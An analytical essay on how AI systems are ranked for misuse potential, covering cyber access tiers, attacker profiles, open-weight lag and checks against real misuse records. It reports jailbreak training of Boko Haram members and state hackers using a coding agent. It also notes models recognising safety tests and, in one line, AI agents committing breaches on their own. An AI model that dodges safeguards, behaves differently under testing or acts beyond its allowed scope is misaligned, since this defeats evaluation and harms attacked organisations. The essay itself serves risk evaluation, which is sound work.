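When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version would review and patch code but wouldn't write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. It had introduced Blue in August alongside Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised attacks on a company's own systems and other advanced security work.

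By the end of November, Blue membership alone still didn't unlock Astra. OpenAI listed these terms:

| Model | General public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
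| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on Sol, but not on Astra, for people who have only Blue access. Sol may therefore give these users more help with exploits, although Astra is much better at writing them. This probably also explains why Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench when testers gave it Blue access.

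Terms of access don't account for every difference in the table. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Comparing public Astra with GPT-6 Cyber therefore mixes differences in access and ability, a problem that comparing Fable with Mythos avoids.

Approved access also takes effect only when an administrator has enabled it and the user's request invokes it. An evaluator who records only "Daybreak Red" could have mistakenly tested Astra with its standard safeguards.

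### The conditions to record

Each term of access hinders some attackers much more than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a way to identify which. It describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Skill, for example, ranges from being able only to type prompts, to running one's own copy of a model, to altering its weights and beyond.

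Zhang designed the taxonomy for developers of open-weight models and doesn't match its tiers to terms of access. The matches below are inferences from the definitions.

| Condition | Malicious actors it affects most |
|---|---|
| Who may use the system | Excludes people working alone with only public resources, but not an insider at an approved organisation |
| Identity checks | Deter people with little time or money; an organised group may be able to use someone else's identity |
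| Monitoring and bans | Hinder projects that take months and many requests more than those that need a few answers |
| Price | Limits how often someone with less than $1,000 can try |
| Fine-tuning service | Helps people who know how to retrain a model but have no access to its weights |
| Downloadable weights | Help anyone who can run a model, and also less skilled people who use copies that others have altered |
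| Theft of weights | Possible mainly for criminal syndicates, insiders and states |

Two of Zhang's example profiles show why an evaluator should record the conditions separately. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with under $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five that has about a week, at least $50,000 and rented infrastructure.

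The researcher would look like a good candidate for a programme that admits biologists, because the university affiliation and training are real. Vetting by institution might therefore stop a novice and admit a more dangerous person. Monitoring is the better protection against the researcher, since months of requests give the developer time to notice a pattern. The criminals are harder to catch by monitoring, but they would struggle to pass as an established security company within a week.

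Unapproved users could try to get in with stolen login details. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key isn't enough by itself. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for outsiders. Without this rule, approving one reseller could give access to all its customers.

Evaluators should also check how much of a customer's use the developer can see. Customers who arrange for OpenAI not to retain their data must set up a separate safety process to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so a trusted tester's results may overstate what a higher-risk account would get from the same product.

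Almost anyone can afford a single attempt. tbreak reports that Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek got less far per run, but its lower price matters to an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

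Fine-tuning can also weaken a hosted model's refusals, so an evaluator should record whether the company offers it for that model, who may use it and whether anyone screens the training data.

RAND has defined five levels of attacker who might steal a model's weights, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft. This is a fair reason to treat theft as mainly a problem of syndicates and states, but only while the thieves keep the weights to themselves, because publishing them would make the model open-weight.

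### Why publication can't be undone

A developer that hosts a model can tighten its filters, close accounts or shut the model down. It can't do any of this to a downloaded copy. Removing a copy's refusals also costs little money, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Deleting the original download page doesn't delete existing copies.

The rank of a hosted system can change when its developer changes the terms of access. Anthropic loosened its rules between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which allows searches for flaws in source code that the earlier version blocked. In June, OpenAI was offering vetted customers GPT-5.5 under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and by November it had two tiers covering more than ten models. Developers can have good reasons for such changes, including complaints from defenders whose legitimate work the filters block. But a developer could also relax its terms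 to keep up with a competitor, or publish the weights of a model it no longer sells.

Evaluators can date each rank, name the terms of access it assumes and give the score without safeguards beside it. For Fable, that second score is Mythos 5.1's, which shows how far Fable could rise if Anthropic removed the restrictions. A developer can't impose new restrictions on an open-weight model it has already released, because attackers can keep using the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

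### How long a restriction lowers the overall risk

Restricting a closed model protects people only until attackers can get similar help elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the most capable closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

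AISI measured the lag by finding an older closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. But on the network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been out for seven months and wasn't at the frontier itself, so the range of 4 to 7 months understates DeepSeek's lag.

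We can use the lag to estimate the benefit of a restriction. Let *h* be the extra harm per month if everyone could use the closed model freely, *s* the share of that harm the restriction prevents, and *L* the lag in months. Then

harm avoided = *h* × *s* × *L*.

If free access would add ten successful attacks a month and the restriction would stop 80% of them, the restriction would prevent eight attacks a month, but only until attackers could use an open-weight equivalent. It would prevent 56 attacks in total if the equivalent arrived after seven months, and 32 if it arrived after four.

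This calculation assumes that the lag stays the same, that models with equal test scores help attackers equally, that attackers switch as soon as they can, and that nobody steals the closed model first. The true lag may be shorter than estimated because AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. It may be longer after a sudden advance, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April.

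On these assumptions, open-weight models would match the abilities models had in April between August and November 2026, and those of Mythos 5.1 and Astra between January and April 2027. Kimi K3, whose developer had planned to release the weights at the end of July, provides an early but inconclusive check. The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, which could mean that the lag has grown or just that too little time had passed.

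Restrictions are useful even if they delay attackers by only a few months. If developers restrict every new frontier model, attackers stay several months behind where they would otherwise be, even though each restriction expires. Defenders can also use the time to remove flaws permanently. Once everyone has patched a flaw, an exploit for it is of little use, even if an open-weight model can later write one. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to examine the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and gave the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

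This benefit depends on enough defenders getting access to the restricted model. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, keeping out most defenders could waste much of the time the restriction provides.

### The marginal-risk argument

A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because attackers can already download a comparable one, such as GLM-5.2, and that withholding it would deprive legitimate users without improving safety. This argument is sound but limited, and the formula above uses the same reasoning when it counts no benefit after the lag has passed.

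A hosted model is a poor baseline for measuring the risk that an open-weight release adds, because the hosted model's developer can still withdraw it. Price also matters, because the cheaper of two equally capable models can add risk by letting attackers try more often. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Zhang adds that developers who assume different attackers measure added risk from different starting points, so their results can't be compared.

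The main reply is that small increases add up, which is the reason for using a fixed baseline. Suppose 5% of attackers succeed with the best model now available, and each new release raises the success rate by a tenth. The first release adds only half a percentage point, which its developer can fairly call marginal. After ten such releases, each compared only with the one before, 13% of attackers succeed.

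A developer could answer that holding back its own model wouldn't have stopped the other nine. This may well be true, but it supports a rule that binds all ten developers rather than ignoring the total. The excuse can also be circular. Two companies might each publish a model because they expect the other to, when neither would have gone first.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons would show this growth. A ranking could list each system's added risk twice, once against the best alternative available today and once against a baseline from a fixed date. The first comparison helps to judge a single release, and the second shows how much a series of releases has changed the risk.

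## What misuse of deployed systems shows

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a misuse ranking predicted which systems would later help malicious users most. Researchers have compared test scores with laboratory trials, and random attack searches with expert ones, but they were only comparing one test with another. Testing a ranking's predictions requires records of what happened after people began using the systems, and the available records are limited. OpenAI has measured how several of its models answered ordinary users. Companies, journalists and one terrorism researcher have described cases of real misuse.

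### Forecasts of how a model will answer

The closest thing to a proper check is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grading model then counted the bad replies. After the release, they graded about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 the same way.

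The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released, but later improved the simulation and registered new ones. The model was already in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the results.

The study covered 20 categories of behaviour. Nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. The other 11 are kinds of content OpenAI disallows, and only some involve a malicious user. Violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism come closest to misuse, because they include helping people with crimes or extremist causes. Hate and harassment can also be misuse, while self-harm and emotional reliance mostly concern users who are at risk. None of the categories is specific to biology or hacking.

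Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The simulation beat OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, in 6 of the 9 categories where the two could be compared. Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

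In the three categories closest to misuse, the simulation did better than both alternatives. The figures are bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | Forecast from simulation | Estimate from Challenging Prompts | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

We shouldn't conclude too much from three categories picked out after the results were known. But Williams and colleagues also give the actual rates for three earlier models, so we can check whether each test ranked successive models correctly.

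| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Each row contains three changes from one model to the next, for a total of nine. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of eight, and Challenging Prompts predicted two. Challenging Prompts found no failures on extremism in any of the four models, so it could not rank them in that category, and it got four of the other six changes wrong. The sample is small, and the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made in retrospect, but the results suggest that ranking models by their failures on a fixed set of difficult prompts may be unreliable.

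The actual rates don't produce a single ranking either. GPT-5 was the worst of the four models on violent wrongdoing and the best on extremism, and GPT-5.4 was the reverse. Even someone who knew exactly how every model had answered would have to decide which category mattered more in order to rank them.

These rates are also an imperfect measure of misuse potential. They count replies that broke the rules, whether or not those replies would have helped anyone do harm. They depend on what people asked, and a single model's rate often varied more from week to week than rates differed from one model to the next. The sample left out OpenAI's coding agent and companies' direct connections to the models, where a serious hacker would be more likely to work.

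The simulation's largest gap is rare disasters. If a model gives catastrophic help once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The simulation also reuses old conversations, so it can't include requests that people will make only after they have a more capable model.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method without access to a company's records. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, an evaluator comparing four models would get about two of the six pairs wrong on average. The test compared only OpenAI's models with each other, and nobody has shown that the method works across companies.

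### Which systems malicious users have chosen

Reports of real misuse cover much more serious behaviour, but far less precisely. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September, yet Claude models ranked low for cyberattacks in Concordia AI's risk index for that quarter.

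One case isn't enough to show that the index was wrong, but this one fits the hypothetical system A, which was the most dangerous only when attackers kept trying, as a state-sponsored group can.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes less clear-cut cases. The company found about 35 research efforts of concern in 30 days but couldn't be sure that the people behind them intended harm. Some of these people turned to less restricted models. Anthropic counts these cases even if another company's model, or a downloaded one, provided most of the help.

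The most detailed evidence about a violent group comes from Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, who studied Boko Haram, the insurgency in north-east Nigeria. The university published her report on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two factions. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that the interviewees named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

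The former members said they had used AI to plan attacks, design explosives, repair weapons and adapt drones. They said foreign Islamic State fighters introduced it to one faction around 2023 and taught members how to get around safeguards. NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* adds that the trainers arranged accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and that one faction had a 23-member AI unit.

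The evidence has serious limits. Juelich couldn't independently confirm several of the claims, and Premium Times notes that the report contains no platform records or forensic data. Juelich also cautions that the study shows only that former members thought AI made the group more capable, not whether it did, so it is much weaker evidence about uplift than about use.

Other cases are known only in outline. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about making toxic substances such as ricin.

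### The choices beside the rankings

The six chatbots Boko Haram used don't show the preference for weak safeguards that we would expect if ease of misuse decided which systems people chose. They include Grok, which did worst on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026, but also Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers' models did best.

The comparison is loose. The former members described use that began in 2023, with models FAR.AI never tested. There are no figures for how much they used each chatbot, and some may have said "ChatGPT" when they meant any chatbot. Two anecdotes from NDTV are too few to establish a preference. In one, a commander analysed battlefield footage with ChatGPT, and in the other, an AI specialist answered a question about unfamiliar guns with "Just ask Grok".

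Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against extremists' use of the internet, has published a ranking closer to what Boko Haram wanted. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that the organisation put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded 2,339 answers. The models gave a full refusal 57% of the time. Two open-weight models with their safety training removed did worst, complying with 89% and 100% of requests.

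Neither of those models seems to match anything on Boko Haram's list, which consists of well-known consumer brands. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A chatbot that works on a phone and sometimes refuses may therefore suit them better than an altered model they have to run themselves. In Boko Haram's case, the trainers had also paid for the subscriptions.

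The ranking by Tech Against Terrorism is fairly coarse. It averages 87 answers per model, so a refusal rate near 57% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Changing the stated purpose of a request, without changing its technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. With an effect that large, two models could easily change places if the testers had worded the questions differently. The report also classes about a third of answers as "meaningful uplift" because graders thought they went beyond an easy web search, but nobody measured whether the answers helped a person do anything.

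Before these results, the Combating Terrorism Center had noted that US agencies appeared to have no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Their agreements with AI companies covered cyber, biological and chemical risks. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported its own test. According to Homeland Security Newswire, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. The result is worrying, but it can't be used to rank the four systems because they all failed.

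### Why case counts are not a ranking

It would be tempting to count the published cases for each system and treat the total as its real-world rank. On that basis Claude would look unusually dangerous, since Anthropic has published both the espionage case and the 35 research efforts. But the number of published cases depends on at least three things besides how much a system helps:

published cases = users × attempts per user × share that the developer detects and reports.

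The figures below are invented, but the differences between the systems are not extreme.

| | Popular hosted system | Smaller hosted system | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million | Unknown |
| Serious attempts per million users | 1 | 4 | Unknown |
| Serious attempts in total | 100 | 40 | Unknown |
| Share detected and reported | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Published cases | 50 | 4 | 0 |

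The popular system has more than 12 times as many published cases as the smaller one, although its users are only a quarter as likely to attempt misuse. Part of the difference comes from its size and part from its developer's better monitoring. If the smaller system's developer improved its monitoring, the system's published cases would rise and it would appear to have become more dangerous, even though it would probably be less dangerous than before.

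The zero in the last column is the most misleading figure. Nobody watches what people do with a model on their own computer, so misuse is discovered only if the police seize the machine or the user tells someone. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a keyword search on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, finds about 15,000 models altered with the intention that they not refuse requests, but we have almost no idea how many of their users intend harm.

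Lists of misuse cases can include failed attempts, so a system that attracts many malicious users and refuses nearly all of them could have a long list and still have low misuse potential. A count of "AI incidents" may also include events with no malicious user. The breaches that AI agents committed on their own in 2026 affected many organisations, but they are evidence about how well developers control their models, not about how much those models would help a criminal.

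Juelich's interviews avoid one of these problems because they don't depend on any company's monitoring. The former insurgents could name a downloaded model as easily as a hosted one. But people who leave an armed group may not resemble those who stay, and 27 people from one insurgency can't represent the lone chemists and criminal gangs that misuse rankings also cover.

### What a quiet year can show

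The harms that rankings are mainly meant to anticipate are so rare that even perfect records would say little for a long time. Suppose one system would cause an average of 0.1 serious incidents a year and another 0.02. The first is five times as dangerous. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is *e*^(−0.1), or about 90%, for the first system and *e*^(−0.02), or about 98%, for the second. The chance that neither has an incident is

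*e*^(−0.1) × *e*^(−0.02) = *e*^(−0.12) ≈ 89%.

In about nine years out of ten, neither system would have a recorded incident. We would wait more than eight years on average for the first one, and it would have a one in six chance of involving the safer system. Showing that the two systems differ at the usual 0.05 threshold would take at least six incidents, all from the more dangerous system. At these rates, six incidents would take about 50 years, but both models would be obsolete within two or three years.

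A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a system was wrongly ranked as dangerous, and equally weak evidence that the safeguards worked. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes generating detailed scenarios of catastrophes that haven't happened, so that analysts can assign probabilities to them. This would help with harms that have never been recorded, but the probabilities would also need checking.

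Less serious misuse is common enough to test a ranking sooner, but it is easy to read too much into a match when few systems are ranked. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the true order perfectly about 4% of the time. With three systems it would do so about 17% of the time, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence for the ranking.

Getting a ranking of four systems nearly right is weak evidence of skill. Four of the 24 possible orders are either correct or have just one neighbouring pair swapped, so a random ranking would do at least this well 17% of the time. Ties also make a match by chance more likely. FAR.AI's July leaderboard tied two of its four models, so two of the 24 orders would match it, and a random ranking would have a one in 12 chance of doing so. If an evaluator ranked four systems at random in each of five fields and reported only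 the best match, that match would be perfect 19% of the time.

### What safety tests leave out

Existing tests may not predict misuse well, even with better records to compare them with. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results on tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

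In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks with triggers chosen in advance. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. A pass or fail benchmark without severity levels counts a rude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each.

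Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each result by how often people actually make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category.

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, which look like similar results. Weighted by how often each appears in WildChat, they imply about 1 harmful answer in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. (The figures in the paper for two other categories don't fit the formula, apparently because two of the shares have changed places.)

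This is a clear improvement for common harms. For catastrophic misuse, the weighting also needs to include severity, because requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that they would otherwise hardly affect the total. If such requests are a thousand times rarer than requests for help with fraud, but each success does a million times as much damage, they should count for a thousand times more. The shares also need to come from the system being ranked, because a chatbot with a reputation for answering anything will probably attract a different mix of requests from one that people use at work.

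Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and most tests are easy to detect. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

The people best placed to check public rankings against actual misuse may not be using published tests much. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they based their own safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, not published benchmarks. One developer didn't know whether anyone was using a benchmark their team had released. The sample is very small, and the benchmarks dealt with matters such as mental health and bias, not weapons. But if the pattern is general,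 companies hold the data that could validate public rankings and have little reason to make the comparison.

### Checks that are feasible now

The most useful figure developers could publish is probably the rate of attempted misuse per million users, by field, with the share of attempts that got substantial help. This would correct for a system's popularity, but developers would also have to estimate how many cases they miss, because the number they find depends on how closely they monitor use.

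An outside team could estimate how much misuse a developer's monitoring misses by planting accounts that imitate malicious users. Suppose the team runs 50 such accounts and the monitoring catches 40. If the developer also caught 200 real cases in that period, the true number is probably nearer 250. A second developer that caught 100 real cases but only 10 of the 50 planted accounts would have about 500, twice as many as the first despite having half as many known cases. The estimate depends on how well the planted accounts imitate real misuse, since skilled attackers are harder to catch than testers who follow a script, but it would be far better than comparing raw counts.

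Developers would need to agree on what counts as an attempt. They could publish totals without revealing anyone's conversations, as OpenAI did in its simulation study. Open-weight models have no equivalent, so researchers will have to depend on interviews, court cases and seized computers.

Evaluators could also register their rankings in advance. A useful registration would name the exact system versions and terms of access, the kind of attacker, the outcome to measure, the period covered and the rule for scoring the result. It would include more than four systems if possible. Six systems can be ranked in 720 orders, compared with 24 for four, so a close match between the ranking and the outcome would be less likely to occur by chance.

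The OpenAI study shows why registering forecasts matters. With the forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release, the comparison with Challenging Prompts had a p-value of 0.13. It fell to 0.006 after the researchers improved the simulation, then rose to 0.047 after they corrected the error. Each change was reasonable, and Williams and colleagues published all three results. Without that record, readers would have seen only the last figure, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and could not have known how much it had changed.

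For catastrophic misuse, the alternative is to predict what the first case will look like. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may occur. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper in October 2026. Juelich co-wrote it, so the paper and the Boko Haram study aren't entirely separate sources.

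Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects a major event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He and his colleagues count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. His expectation is in effect a coarse misuse ranking with two levels, with well-protected closed systems in the lower one.

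The prediction is testable only if someone decides beforehand which closed systems have poor safeguards. Otherwise, people could treat any successful attack as proof that the system's safeguards were poor. FAR.AI's pass mark could serve as the test, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had already failed to meet it by July. Investigators would also have to find out which system the attackers used, which may be difficult if they used a downloaded system or several systems at once.

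A single event would still change our confidence in the ranking less than we might expect. Suppose that, if the ranking is right, there is a 90% chance that the first major attack involves one of the systems ranked as dangerous. If the ranking is worthless, the chance is those systems' share of all use, say 60%. Someone who began 50% confident in the ranking should then rise only to 60% if the attack involved one of those systems, and fall to 20% if it involved a well-protected closed system instead.

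Casper also made a prediction that evaluators can check much sooner, without waiting for an attack. He said open-weight models tend to stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. AISI could test this with the tasks it already uses to measure the lag. The result would show whether forecasts of ability are reliable, but not whether malicious people go on to use the most capable systems.
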